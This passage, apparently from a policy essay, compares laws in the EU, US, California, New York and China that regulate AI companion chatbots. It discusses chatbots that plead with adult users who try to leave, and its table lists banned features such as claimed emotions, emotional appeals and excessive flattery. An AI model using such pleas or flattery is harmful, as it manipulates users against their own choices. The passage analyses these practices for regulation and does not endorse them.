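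Legislators have reasons for drawing the line at 18, even though it seems odd to permit the conduct toward adults if it is wrong. Adults can choose a possessive vampire character with some idea of what they are choosing, and American courts accept more protection for children than for adults. But De Freitas and colleagues tested chatbot farewells on adults, and all of Chen and Hiniker's participants were at least 18 when their relationships began. Adult choice is a good argument for allowing affection, which people ask for, but a much weaker one for allowing pleas that begin when they have decided to stop.

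| Law | Conduct covered | People protected | Harm required | Is disclosure a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Failing to tell users that they are dealing with an AI | Everyone | No | Yes, disclosure is the duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour | Everyone | Yes, significant harm, actual or likely | No, though it is evidence of what the user knew |
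| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading and aggressive practices | Consumers, with special regard to vulnerable groups | No, but a likely effect on a transactional decision | Not against pressure; it may help against a charge of misleading |
| US FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practices | Consumers | Substantial injury for unfairness, none for deception | It may help against either charge |
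| California SB 243 (2025) | Missing AI notices, break reminders and suicide protocols | Users generally, with extra duties for known minors | Only for private suits | Yes, for the notice duties |
| California SB 1119 (conduct rules from July 2027) | Failing to take reasonable measures against fourteen outputs, including claimed emotions and excessive flattery | Under-18s | Only for private suits | No |
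| New York's companion law (November 2025) | Missing AI notices and suicide protocols | All users | No | Yes, for the notice duties |
| New York S9051B (from January 2027) | Twelve features, including simulated emotions, emotional appeals and flattery | Under-18s, and adults until an age check | No | No |
| China's rules on human-like services (July 2026) | Failing to detect distress, intervene in crises or limit excessive use | All users, adults included | No | No, a notice doesn't replace the other duties |
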